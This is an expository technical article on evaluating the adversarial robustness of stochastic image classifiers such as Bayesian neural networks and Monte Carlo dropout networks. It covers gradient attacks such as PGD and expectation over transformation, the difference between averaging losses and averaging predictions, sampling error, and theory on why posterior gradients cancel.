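# Vanishing averaged gradients in white-box attacks on stochastic neural networks, and attacks that start from a transferred example

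## How a model with random predictions is attacked

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Most are deterministic, so the same picture always gives the same probabilities. A stochastic neural network randomly draws its weights, the units it switches off, or noise on the input each time it predicts, and it usually returns the average over several draws. Researchers build these networks mainly to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. Some have also claimed that they resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake.

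Testing that claim requires attacking the model, and the standard attacks follow gradients. A stochastic model's gradient is random, so the attacker usually averages it over many draws. That average can be close to zero even when small changes to the input would fool the model. The attack then stalls, and the model's measured robustness is higher than its true robustness.

### Adversarial examples and gradient attacks

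Let x be an input with true label y, and let L be the loss, a number that grows as the network puts less probability on y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. The attacker looks for the small change δ that raises the loss most:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

The norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so the allowed region is a box around x, although researchers call it a ball of radius ε. With pixel values between 0 and 1, common choices are ε = 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). If the network misclassifies x + δ, that input is an adversarial example.

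Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest gradient attack. They replaced the loss near x by a linear approximation, L(x) + g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Inside the box this sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient component. The result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

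$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the step shifts the output by εmn, so tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the output. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, with m = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the shift is 7.84, though no pixel moves by more than a tenth of its range. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a logistic regression that separates 3s from 7s, where the linear reasoning is exact, and raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

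Deep networks are only roughly linear, and a single long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

where α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the allowed box. Take a pixel that starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01. Three upward steps bring it to 0.53. A fourth would bring it to 0.54, and the projection returns it to 0.53.

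PGD can get stuck because the loss has many local maxima inside the box, so attackers often repeat the run from random starting points. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better. But their networks were deterministic, and the conjecture assumes that the gradient is informative. The sign step also relies on an informative gradient. It discards the gradient's length, so a short gradient moves the input as far as a long one. But where a component of the gradient is exactly zero, the step leaves that coordinate of the input unchanged, and when the gradient is short compared with the random error in its estimate, many of the signs are noise.

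### Where the random draws come from

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, define a stochastic classifier as a function f(x, Θ) of an input and a random vector Θ. Its prediction is the expected value of f over Θ. For a neural network nobody can usually compute that expectation exactly, so in practice the model averages over S draws:

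$$f^{S}(x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} f(x, \theta_s)$$

When f returns class probabilities, this average is the mean prediction, and the model predicts the class with the highest average probability. The definition covers Bayesian neural networks and dropout networks, the two types that matter most here, and also networks that add noise to their inputs.

Ordinary training looks for one good setting of the weights w. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) instead has a probability distribution over settings, called the posterior. By Bayes' rule, the posterior p(w | D) is proportional to p(D | w) p(w), where the prior p(w) describes which weights are plausible before training and the likelihood p(D | w) measures how well the weights fit the training data D. Each set of weights drawn from the posterior, called a posterior sample, defines a complete network, and the BNN averages the probabilities that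 these networks output. Samples are hard to obtain because the posterior of a modern network spans millions of dimensions.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples from the posterior by simulating a particle whose motion is guided by the gradient of the posterior density. The positions it visits become exact posterior samples in the limit of a long run. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, applied HMC to image classifiers and needed 512 specialised processors, because a single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. HMC is therefore mostly a research tool, but it is valuable because if a BNN sampled this way is easy to fool, a crude approximation of the posterior is unlikely to be the cause.

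Variational inference avoids most of the computation. It picks a simple family of distributions and uses optimisation to find the member closest to the posterior, after which drawing samples takes little computation. In Bayes by Backprop, the method of *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015), each weight has its own distribution. The simple family may not contain the true posterior, so the samples can differ systematically from samples of the true posterior.

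Monte Carlo dropout takes even less computation. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. At test time, engineers normally turn it off and scale the weights to compensate. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015), Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the network T times with different random masks and averaging the results. According to the paper's appendix, dropout before every weight layer amounts to variational inference in a BNN. The method needs no change to the network, which helps to explain why it remains in use. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) adopts it for image classifiers and cites earlier work that found 50 passes a reasonable compromise between quality and computation.

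### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

A robustness claim means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the tests discussed here, the attacker succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, and can change each pixel by at most ε. The attack is white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the model and its parameters and can compute gradients.

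Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, let the attacker know the distribution of the random draws made at test time but not their values. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, justify this rule by analogy with cryptography, where the algorithm is public and only the key is secret. A legitimate secret must be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Fresh draws at each prediction meet this standard, but a random vector chosen once and added to every output does not, since an attacker could recover it by subtraction.

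An attacker of a Bayesian neural network (BNN) can draw as many posterior samples as they like but cannot know which ones the model will use to classify the altered image. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) used 10 posterior samples at each attack step and scored the result on the mean prediction of 100 samples.

The attacker thus computes the attack on one random model, but another makes the prediction. Däubener and Fischer derived how far the attack must then move the input when each class score is a linear function of the input. Let the margin be the true class's score minus a rival's, and let α now be the angle between the attack and the direction that would shrink this margin fastest at test time. The required distance is the margin divided by the product of its gradient's length and cos α. With a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 2, a perfectly aimed attack must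 move the input by 0.5. An attack that is 60 degrees off must move it by 1, and at 90 degrees or more no distance is enough. Using more draws per attack step tends to reduce the angle, though a finite number will almost never reduce it to zero. Some of a stochastic model's resistance is therefore real under this threat model, and a low attack success rate is not by itself evidence of a faulty test.

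Users of a BNN see its mean prediction, so that is the natural criterion for whether an attack has succeeded. Suppose there are two classes and three draws give the true class probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. The mean is 0.57, so the model is right, although two of the three draws are wrong. A defence that answers with a single draw needs another criterion, because the same image would fool it two times in three. For two such defences, Athalye and colleagues also counted an attack as successful only if the model erred ten times out of ten. An image that fools two draws in three would meet that standard less than 2% of the time. Success rates measured under different criteria are not directly comparable.

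### Why robust accuracy is only an upper bound

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under every allowed change. An evaluation measures the share for which one particular attack found no change that causes a wrong answer. Each successful attack produces an actual adversarial example, but a failure may mean either that none exists or that the attack searched badly. If a model classifies 90 of 100 clean images correctly and an attack fools it on 30 of those, its measured robust accuracy is 60%, and its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 60%.

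The gap can be large even on ordinary networks. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports such results as upper bounds, and for one MNIST classifier the bound from PGD was more than 22 percentage points higher than the bound from a different attack. On a stochastic model the bound also has sampling error, because an image close to the decision boundary may be classified differently from one set of draws to the next.

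Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, and one successful attack is enough to disprove that. They add that hiding the gradient can make a gradient-based attack fail without removing any adversarial examples.

### Three kinds of gradient obfuscation

In gradient obfuscation, adversarial examples exist but the attacker cannot find them by following the gradients. Athalye and colleagues reserved the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design necessarily has this effect. Feng and colleagues apply it to any gradients too uninformative for the attacker to solve the maximisation problem. The wider sense suits BNNs better, since their designers were mostly concerned with uncertainty rather than attackers.

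Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference and concluded that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. They distinguished three kinds:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the model contains a step that has no useful derivative, or because of numerical errors. One defence replaced each pixel value by a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the string as it was, and the derivative is zero. The defence's own authors measured 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. With a smooth substitute for the encoding when computing gradients, Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0%.
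- **Stochastic gradients** vary from draw to draw, so the gradient of a single draw is a poor guide to the behaviour of the model as a whole.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** are too small or too large to use. In the defences they studied, the cause was very deep computation, for instance a long optimisation loop that cleans the image before the network classifies it.

For stochastic gradients the proposed remedy was averaging. Expectation over transformation (EOT) rests on the fact that the gradient of an expected value equals the expected value of the gradient, which the attacker can estimate from k draws:

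$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[f(x,\theta)\big] = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\nabla_x f(x,\theta)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(x,\theta_i)$$

The attacker uses this average in each PGD step, which takes k times as much computation. A variant in *Adv-BNN* (2018) takes one fresh draw per step, so the averaging happens over the course of the attack. It also matters whether the attacker averages the losses or the predictions.

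EOT worked well against the defences on which Athalye and colleagues used it. One of them, stochastic activation pruning, is a weighted form of dropout that stays on at test time. The paper that introduced it tested it only with a single step along the gradient of a single draw. Athalye and colleagues used ten draws per step and repaired a numerical fault that made gradients explode, which reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 0.031. Another defence resized and padded each image at random. The original paper reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack it tested and dismissed an attack over more random choices as computationally impossible. EOT reduced the accuracy to 0%.

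However, averaging gradients over draws helps little when they nearly cancel. Suppose the loss rises with a certain pixel at a rate of 3 under one draw and falls at a rate of 2.9 under another. The mean slope is only 0.05. If the expected gradient really is this small, taking more draws estimates it more precisely but doesn't make it larger, so averaging replaces the problem of stochastic gradients with that of vanishing gradients. Very confident predictions can make this worse, because their gradients may be so small that the computer rounds them to zero. Feng and colleagues found both averaged gradients and extreme network outputs in the code behind earlier claims that BNNs are robust. For a large fraction of the inputs, the attack had used a gradient of exactly zero.

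## Averaging the loss or averaging the prediction

An attacker who averages over draws can either average the losses of the draws or average the predictions and compute the loss of the result. With the cross-entropy, these give different gradients, and researchers call both EOT. Athalye and colleagues defined EOT as optimising the classifier's expected output, whereas Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, write it as the average of the loss gradients of separate draws. Feng and colleagues recommend using the loss of the average prediction and regard averaging the gradients as a weaker attack when the loss is convex.

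### Two gradients from the same draws

Let p_i be the probability that draw i gives to the true class, and let there be N draws. The loss of draw i is L(p_i) = −log p_i. The gradient of the average loss is

$$g_{\text{loss}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla L(p_i) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\nabla p_i}{p_i}$$

The mean prediction gives the true class the probability p̄, the average of the p_i. The gradient of its loss is

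$$g_{\text{mean}} = \nabla L(\bar p) = -\frac{\sum_i \nabla p_i}{\sum_j p_j} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\, \nabla L(p_i)$$

The last form follows because ∇p_i equals −p_i∇L(p_i). Both gradients are therefore weighted averages of the same N vectors. The average loss gives every draw the weight 1/N, while the loss of the mean weights each draw in proportion to p_i, so draws that are already fooled get little weight.

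The gradient g_mean is also a positive multiple of −∇p̄, the direction in which the mean probability of the true class falls fastest. The sign step in PGD discards the positive factor. The attack on the expected output that Athalye and colleagues defined therefore takes the same steps as an attack on the loss of the mean if the classifier outputs a probability.

Jensen's inequality relates the two losses. The value of a convex function at an average is never larger than the average of its values, and −log is convex, so

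$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i\Big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(-\log p_i\big)$$

If the loss of the mean prediction is high, the average loss is high too, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose that nine draws out of ten give the true class a probability of 0.9 and the tenth gives it a probability near zero. The mean probability is still about 0.81, while the average loss grows without limit as the tenth probability approaches zero. An attack can therefore keep raising the average loss while bringing the model hardly any closer to a mistake.

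Jensen's inequality does not prove this will happen in a given attack, because it compares the values of two losses, not the paths that PGD takes on them. Feng and colleagues corrected averaged gradients together with other errors, so their experiments do not settle how much the choice matters either.

### Three draws, one of them already fooled

In a problem with two classes, three draws might give the true class probabilities of 0.01, 0.9 and 0.9. The mean prediction is 0.60, so the model is right. The loss of the mean prediction is 0.51, but the average of the three losses is 1.61. A deterministic network with a loss of 1.61 would give the true class a probability of 0.20 and would be wrong.

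To see which draws each gradient acts on, let m_i = log(p_i/(1 − p_i)) be the margin of draw i. With two classes this is the true class's score minus the other's, before the network converts scores into probabilities. Since ∇p_i = p_i(1 − p_i)∇m_i, the two gradients become

$$g_{\text{loss}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{3} \frac{1-p_i}{3}\,\nabla m_i, \qquad g_{\text{mean}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{3} \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_j p_j}\,\nabla m_i$$

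| Probability of the true class | Weight in the average loss | Share | Weight in the loss of the mean | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.330 | 83% | 0.005 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.033 | 8% | 0.050 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 0.033 | 8% | 0.050 | 47% |

An attacker who uses the average loss puts 83% of the weight on the draw that is already fooled. Even if that draw's probability drops from 0.01 to zero, the mean prediction only falls from 0.603 to 0.600. Lowering the other two draws' probabilities from 0.9 to 0.7 would bring the mean to 0.47 and cause an error. This would raise the average loss by 0.17 and require a shift of 1.35 in each of the two margins. Lowering the fooled draw's probability from 0.01 to 0.006 raises the average loss by the same amount, but requires a shift of only 0.5 in one margin.

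The two gradients can have opposite signs. Suppose that brightening a pixel lowers the margin of the fooled draw at a rate of 1 and raises the other two margins at the same rate. The average loss then rises with brightness at a rate of 0.33 − 0.07 = 0.26, so an attacker who uses it brightens the pixel. The loss of the mean prediction changes at a rate of 0.005 − 0.099, about −0.09, so an attacker who uses that loss darkens the pixel. If the rates stay constant, brightening moves the mean prediction towards 2/3 and never fools the model, while darkening fools it once each margin has shifted by about 1.2.

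*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) uses a third way to average. It tests a classifier that randomly refines each image before classifying it, and averages the log-probabilities over draws. With two classes this is equivalent to averaging the margins, so each draw in the example has a third of the weight. The average margin is then −0.07, or a probability of 0.48, so a model that combined its draws this way would already be wrong. The paper's classifier also uses the averaged log-probabilities as its output, so the attack matches the model. The same attack would not match a BNN that averages probabilities.

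### When the two gradients agree

Däubener and Fischer point out that the two gradients are equal when the loss is linear in the network's output, such as the score of one fixed rival class minus the score of the true class. The equality can fail if the attacker uses the highest-scoring rival class in each draw, because taking a maximum is not linear.

With the cross-entropy, the two gradients are equal when all draws give the true class the same probability, since every weight is then 1/N. They are nearly equal on an unaltered image that all draws classify with similar confidence. For probabilities of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, the weights in the loss of the mean range only from 32.6% to 34.0%. The gradients diverge during the attack, as the true-class probability falls in some draws before others, so a comparison on clean images alone would not show the difference.

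The gradients also coincide when the attacker uses a single draw per step. Over many steps, however, an attack with one fresh draw each time accumulates the loss gradients of individual draws, so it roughly follows the average loss. *Adv-BNN* ran this kind of attack for up to 1,000 steps, saw little change in accuracy after about 20, and concluded that a more persistent attacker would gain almost nothing. But the extra steps only reduce the sampling noise and don't change the attacker's objective.

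Both gradients take N forward and N backward passes, so averaging the loss saves no computation. An attacker with little memory can process the draws one at a time and add up the ∇p_i. The attacker can skip dividing by the sum of the probabilities, because that would not change the sign of any component.

### How many draws to use

A finite number of draws gives only an estimate of the gradient. Suppose that one coordinate of a single draw's gradient has mean μ > 0 and standard deviation σ. The average of N independent draws has the same mean and a standard deviation of σ/√N. If it is roughly normally distributed, then

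$$P(\text{correct sign}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{N}\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For the loss of the mean, the formula applies to the coordinates of −∇p_i, because their sum determines the sign.

With μ/σ = 0.1, the attacker gets the right sign 54% of the time with one draw, 62% with ten and 84% with 100. Reaching 95% takes about 270 draws. This number is inversely proportional to the square of μ/σ, so at a ratio of 0.01 the same reliability takes about 27,000 draws. Wrong signs also undo part of the progress from right ones. If each sign is correct with probability q, the expected rise in the loss is 2q − 1 times that of a step with every sign correct, or 8% of it with one draw and 68% with 100.

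In practice, attackers use far fewer draws than this. Feng and colleagues found no need for more than 10 per step in their attacks on BNNs. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* reports very similar results with 5 and 10. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) makes adversarial examples on a randomised image-cleaning model and transfers them to other defences. Going from 1 draw to 5 raised the success rate substantially. Going to 10 added little and took much longer, because the extra passes did not fit into memory together.

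These numbers don't apply to every model. *DRIFT* (2025) tests a stochastic defence with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. Increasing the draws from 5 to 20 lowered robust accuracy by 5.8 percentage points at ε = 1/255 and by about 19 points at ε between 4/255 and 8/255. At 8/255, going from 10 to 20 draws still lowered it by 6.3 points, so an evaluation that stopped at 10 would have overstated the defence's robustness by at least that much.

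Eustratiadis and colleagues varied the number of draws from 1 to 32 and saw the attack level off at around 16, but a plateau is weak evidence that the estimate is good. If μ/σ is 0.01, the chance of a correct sign is 51.6% with 16 draws and 52.3% with 32, so robust accuracy would hardly change even though the attacker has learned almost nothing about the gradient.

More draws also do not smooth a loss that is rugged as a function of the input, since they only improve the estimate at the current point. Eustratiadis and colleagues therefore averaged over slightly perturbed copies of the image as well. Against parametric noise injection, a defence that adds random noise inside the network, a ten-step attack left 50.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one draw and 49.1% with 16. With 16 perturbed copies and 16 draws for each, it left 34.8%. This took 256 gradients per step. Part of the apparent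 robustness to EOT therefore arose because the attack failed to find a direction that was useful beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the current point.

Sampling noise can also make a model look less robust than it is, because it affects the decision about whether an attack has worked. According to *Stochastic Security* (2020), evaluations typically use 10 to 30 draws for this decision, but some images that look misclassified with about 10 draws are consistently classified correctly with about 150. If the true class has an expected probability of 0.55 and single draws vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.3, an average of 10 draws falls below 0.5 about 30% of the time, and an average of 150 draws does so about 2% of the time. An attacker who checked such an image with 10 draws after each of 40 steps, and stopped at the first apparent success, would almost certainly record a false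 success. It is safer to score the final image on a large, new set of draws.

### Fresh draws or a fixed set

The attacker can take new draws at every step, as Athalye and colleagues do, or reuse one set throughout. With new draws, the errors are independent from step to step and tend to average out. Däubener and Fischer note that an iterative attack may therefore need only a few draws per step.

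In a simple model, a pixel moves up or down by α at each step and stays within ε of its starting value, with μ/σ fixed at 0.1. With one draw per step and α = ε/4, the pixel keeps wandering and on average settles 26% of the way to the correct edge of the box. With 100 draws per step, it settles 94% of the way there. One draw per step gets it 86% of the way if the attacker reduces α to ε/40. This takes around 500 steps, or 500 draws, while the 100-draw attack needs about six steps, or 600 draws. The total number of draws matters more than the number per step, as long as the steps are small enough. An attack with few draws per step, few steps and a large step size averages out little of the noise, either within steps or across them.

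A fixed set of draws makes the stochastic model deterministic. The attacker then has an exact gradient, can tell whether a step raised the loss, and can compare runs from different starting points without noise. But the errors repeat. With 10 fixed draws and the same ratio of 0.1, about 38% of the signs would be wrong for the full model and would stay wrong however long the attack ran, so the resulting example may fool the model on those 10 draws and few others.

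This distinction disappears for some BNNs. A BNN sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo may store a limited set of samples and average over all of them for every prediction. Such a model is deterministic, and a white-box attacker who uses the whole stored set has no sampling error.

The number of gradient computations in an attack is the number of images times the number of steps times the number of draws. At 40 steps and 10 draws, as in the attacks of Feng and colleagues, each image takes 400 gradient computations, and a test set of 10,000 images would take four million. Random restarts multiply this total by the number of restarts.

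### EOT as a transfer attack

Liu and Wei (2025) argue in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* that even a well-estimated average can be the wrong target. They studied diffusion-based purification, a defence that adds random noise to an image, removes it with a generative model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. An EOT attacker optimises against the average over many random draws, but the defence classifies the image using a single new draw. Liu and Wei therefore describe EOT as a transfer attack, in which the attacker makes an adversarial example on one model and tries it on another.

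The mismatch is especially large here because the random draws dominate the purifier's output. Liu and Wei estimate that, for images close to the original, the draws cause about 170 times as much variance in the purified image as the differences between the inputs do. Their derivation also swaps the order of the expectation and the loss, which they note is not exact for the cross-entropy.

To measure the mismatch, they fixed the random seed, ran PGD against the resulting deterministic system, and compared the perturbations from different seeds using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was 0.08 between the perturbations for two seeds, and 0.17 between an EOT perturbation and the one for a fixed seed. If every pixel had moved by the full ε, the signs would have agreed on 54% and 58% of the pixels, respectively.

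Liu and Wei sometimes call these quantities gradients, but the comparison is between the end results of whole attacks, which makes the low values harder to interpret. Two PGD runs on the same deterministic network can also end at different adversarial examples, so some of the disagreement may come from the search rather than from the random draws.

Liu and Wei attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255 with 40 steps, using 15 draws per step for EOT. The system classified about 86% of the clean images correctly.

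| Draws during the attack | Draws at prediction | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed seed | A different fixed seed | 77.4% |
| One fresh draw per step | Fresh | 71.9% |
| 15 fresh draws per step | Fresh | 59.3% |
| One fixed seed | The same seed | 23.7% |

EOT closed only part of the gap between an ordinary attack and one given the seed. Liu and Wei conclude that most of the apparent robustness comes from randomness misdirecting the attacker, and that only the 23.7% is genuine. That conclusion depends on the threat model, because the attack that reached 23.7% used the values of the draws, which the usual rule keeps from the attacker. EOT might also reduce accuracy below 59.3%, since Liu and Wei's theory predicts that many more draws could align the attack better. They had the computing resources for only one run of the EOT experiment, and their CIFAR-10 attacks took ten days on one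 graphics processor.

The argument is weaker for a model evaluated on its mean prediction. The attacker and the model then both average over draws from the same distribution, and the two averages approach the same function as both use more draws. *Stochastic Security* therefore treats the fully averaged classifier as deterministic, even though each draw is random. If a defence predicts from a single draw, the mismatch between the attacker's average and the model's prediction remains even if the attacker uses infinitely many draws.

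Suppose again that μ/σ is 0.1 in every coordinate, and that an attacker knows the mean gradient exactly. The cosine similarity of the mean gradient is about 0.10 with the gradient of a single new draw and about 0.71 with the average gradient of 100 new draws. For small changes of a given Euclidean length, the EOT attack is therefore about 10% as effective as the best attack on the single draw, and about 71% as effective as the best attack on the 100-draw average.

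This does not mean that averaging more predictions makes a model easier to fool. A single draw's gradient is about seven times longer than the 100-draw average's. The extra length exactly offsets the worse alignment, so the EOT attack lowers the expected margin at the same rate in both cases. Däubener and Fischer derived this result and confirmed it in experiments with 100 attack draws. As the number of prediction draws increased from 1 to 100, accuracy under attack stayed at 47% for a dropout network and rose from 35.8% to 36.5% for a BNN. *Exploring the Back Alleys* (2019) reports that attacks succeeded more often on stochastic networks that averaged 10 passes than on networks that used one. It also advises attackers to work from averaged predictions, so a better attack gradient may explain part of that difference.

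A failed EOT attack is therefore better evidence of robustness for a BNN judged on its mean prediction than for a defence that predicts from a single draw, provided the attacker averages the predictions over enough draws. The failed attack can still be misleading evidence if the gradients of the draws cancel.

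## Why gradients of posterior samples cancel

The gradients of a few draws may cancel by coincidence at a particular image, but for BNNs, theory also predicts cancellation everywhere on the data. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) argues that in an idealised limit the expected loss gradient is exactly zero, even when the gradient of each posterior sample is large. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) proves a version for infinitely wide networks. Both papers conclude that gradient-based attacks fail against such BNNs, but the step from cancellation to robustness is much less secure than the proof of cancellation, which is short.

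### Zero loss on the data manifold

Most combinations of pixel values look like static, so realistic images occupy only a small part of pixel space. The theory assumes that these images lie on a smooth set M, the data manifold, which usually has fewer dimensions than pixel space. For example, if one pixel is black in every image, the data lie in a flat subspace with one fewer dimension than pixel space, and brightening that pixel moves an image off M at a right angle.

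Suppose an infinitely wide network has trained on unlimited data until its loss on M is zero everywhere. Carbone and colleagues rely on earlier convergence results for the claim that training reaches zero loss. Since the loss is constant along M, its gradient has no component along M. If M filled a whole ball around an image, the gradient there would be zero in every direction. A gradient-based attack on such a network can therefore work only if M has fewer dimensions than pixel space, and it has to push the image off M. A low-dimensional M does not guarantee that the attack works, because the network can still be robust at many points of M.

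The black pixel example shows why ordinary training leaves this vulnerability. Suppose a linear model computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₂ is the black pixel and equals zero in all the data. The data don't constrain w₂, and plain gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value because each update is proportional to x₂. An attacker who brightens the pixel therefore changes the score by w₂ per unit of brightness, even though the model fits the data perfectly.

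The gradient that remains at zero loss is that of the network's output f, not of the loss. If the loss is the squared error (f − y)², its gradient is 2(f − y)∇f, which is zero when f = y. The gradient of the cross-entropy contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true class, and this factor also goes to zero with the loss. At exactly zero loss, each posterior sample therefore has a zero loss gradient, so there is nothing to cancel. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which published the first paper, sketched a simpler derivation that depends on this factor going to zero. As the data grow, the posterior narrows around the true weights, the prediction matches the label, and the loss gradient disappears. Cancellation matters for the gradient of the output, which the 2022 theorems address, and for the loss gradient when the loss is small but positive.

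### A partner with the opposite slope

Fitting the data does not determine the slope in directions orthogonal to M. In the linear model, replacing w₂ by −w₂ changes no prediction on the data but reverses the slope with respect to the black pixel. Carbone and colleagues generalise this to curved manifolds. They take a trained network f and a point x on M, and add a function h that is zero on M and whose orthogonal gradient at x is −2 times that of f. The sum f + h makes the same predictions as f on M but has the opposite orthogonal gradient at x. A sufficiently wide network can approximate f + h with some setting of its weights. In Bortolussi and colleagues' version, for any vector u orthogonal to M at x, two settings of the weights fit the true function on M and have orthogonal gradients u and −u at x.

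Carbone and colleagues then assume an uninformative prior, such as a uniform distribution or a wide Gaussian. Two networks that agree on M have the same likelihood, so they should have the same posterior weight, and their orthogonal gradients should cancel.

However, the average may not be zero even if every network has a partner. If 90% of the posterior probability belongs to networks with a slope of 1 and 10% to networks with a slope of −1, every network has a partner but the mean slope is 0.8. This can happen even when two partners have equal posterior density, because many more settings of the weights may produce one slope than the other. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that the paper had not shown that the orthogonal gradient has zero posterior mean. Bortolussi and colleagues later stated the missing condition, which is that the weights that produce a given orthogonal gradient must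 have the same total probability as those that produce its opposite.

The 2020 paper presented its result as a theorem. Bortolussi and colleagues, who include everyone who wrote the 2020 paper, describe that result as a conjecture and prove it under different assumptions. The journal version, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025), has the same theorems and also calls the earlier result a conjecture.

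### The proof for Gaussian processes

The proof replaces the network with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. The kernel K(x, x′) is the covariance between the values at x and x′. If the weights of a network have independent Gaussian priors, the distribution of its outputs approaches a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide, and its posterior approaches the posterior of that process.

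For a regression problem with training inputs x₁, …, xₙ and targets y, the posterior mean is

$$m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, K(x, x_i), \qquad a = (K_{XX} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\, y$$

where K_XX contains the covariances between training inputs and σ is the standard deviation of the noise that the model assumes in the targets. The coefficients aᵢ do not depend on x. Now let M be a linear subspace, let v be a unit vector orthogonal to it, and let the kernel depend only on the dot product, K(x, x′) = g(x·x′). The slope of the mean in the direction v is

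$$v \cdot \nabla m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, g'(x \cdot x_i)\,(v \cdot x_i) = 0$$

because v·xᵢ = 0 for every training input. The slope of the mean function is also the mean of the slopes, so the expected orthogonal gradient is zero.

The kernel of a wide, fully connected network also depends on the lengths of x and x′. This adds a term proportional to v·x, which is zero when x itself is on M. In classification, the posterior mean of the function that determines the class probabilities is also a weighted sum of K(x, xᵢ), with different weights, so the same calculation applies. The result holds for any amount of data, although with little data the gradient may still have a component along M.

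For a fully connected network and a flat M, a symmetry argument gives the same result without assuming infinite width. Flipping the sign of every first-layer weight attached to the black pixel reverses the slope in that pixel but leaves all outputs on the data, and therefore the likelihood, unchanged. The prior density is also unchanged if the prior on those weights is symmetric around zero. Because the flip preserves volume in weight space, a slope and its negative are equally likely under the posterior. For any other linear subspace, the flip becomes a reflection of the first-layer weights, and the argument holds if those weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and equal variance.

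The two partners also give the same class probabilities at a point on M, so their gradients orthogonal to M cancel whether the attacker averages losses or predictions.

### What the theorem requires

The theorem is about averages over the exact posterior. In the linear model, the exact posterior of w₂ is its prior, which is centred on zero. Variational inference gives the same distribution if it reaches its optimum, because only the penalty for departing from the prior acts on w₂. Monte Carlo dropout lacks this symmetry about zero because a dropout mask multiplies the trained value of w₂ by zero or a positive constant. The slope therefore never changes sign, and its average over masks is as large as the slope of the ordinary network.

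Both papers expect the bootstrap, which retrains the network on resampled data, to be ineffective because it varies the networks along M. In the linear model, networks that start from the same weights do all have the same w₂. But if each starts from its own random weights, as in a deep ensemble, the values of w₂ scatter around zero and cancel on average. A NeurIPS reviewer asked how deep ensembles fit into the theory. In this example they behave much like a BNN, so the cancellation does not depend on Bayesian inference.

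The assumption that M is linear is a strong one. A linear subspace that contains all 60,000 MNIST training images can exclude only directions in which no image varies, and the theorem guarantees exact cancellation only in those directions. Apart from the pixels near the border that are always black, there are probably few such directions in the 784-pixel space. Most adversarial changes to a digit also alter pixels that vary in the data.

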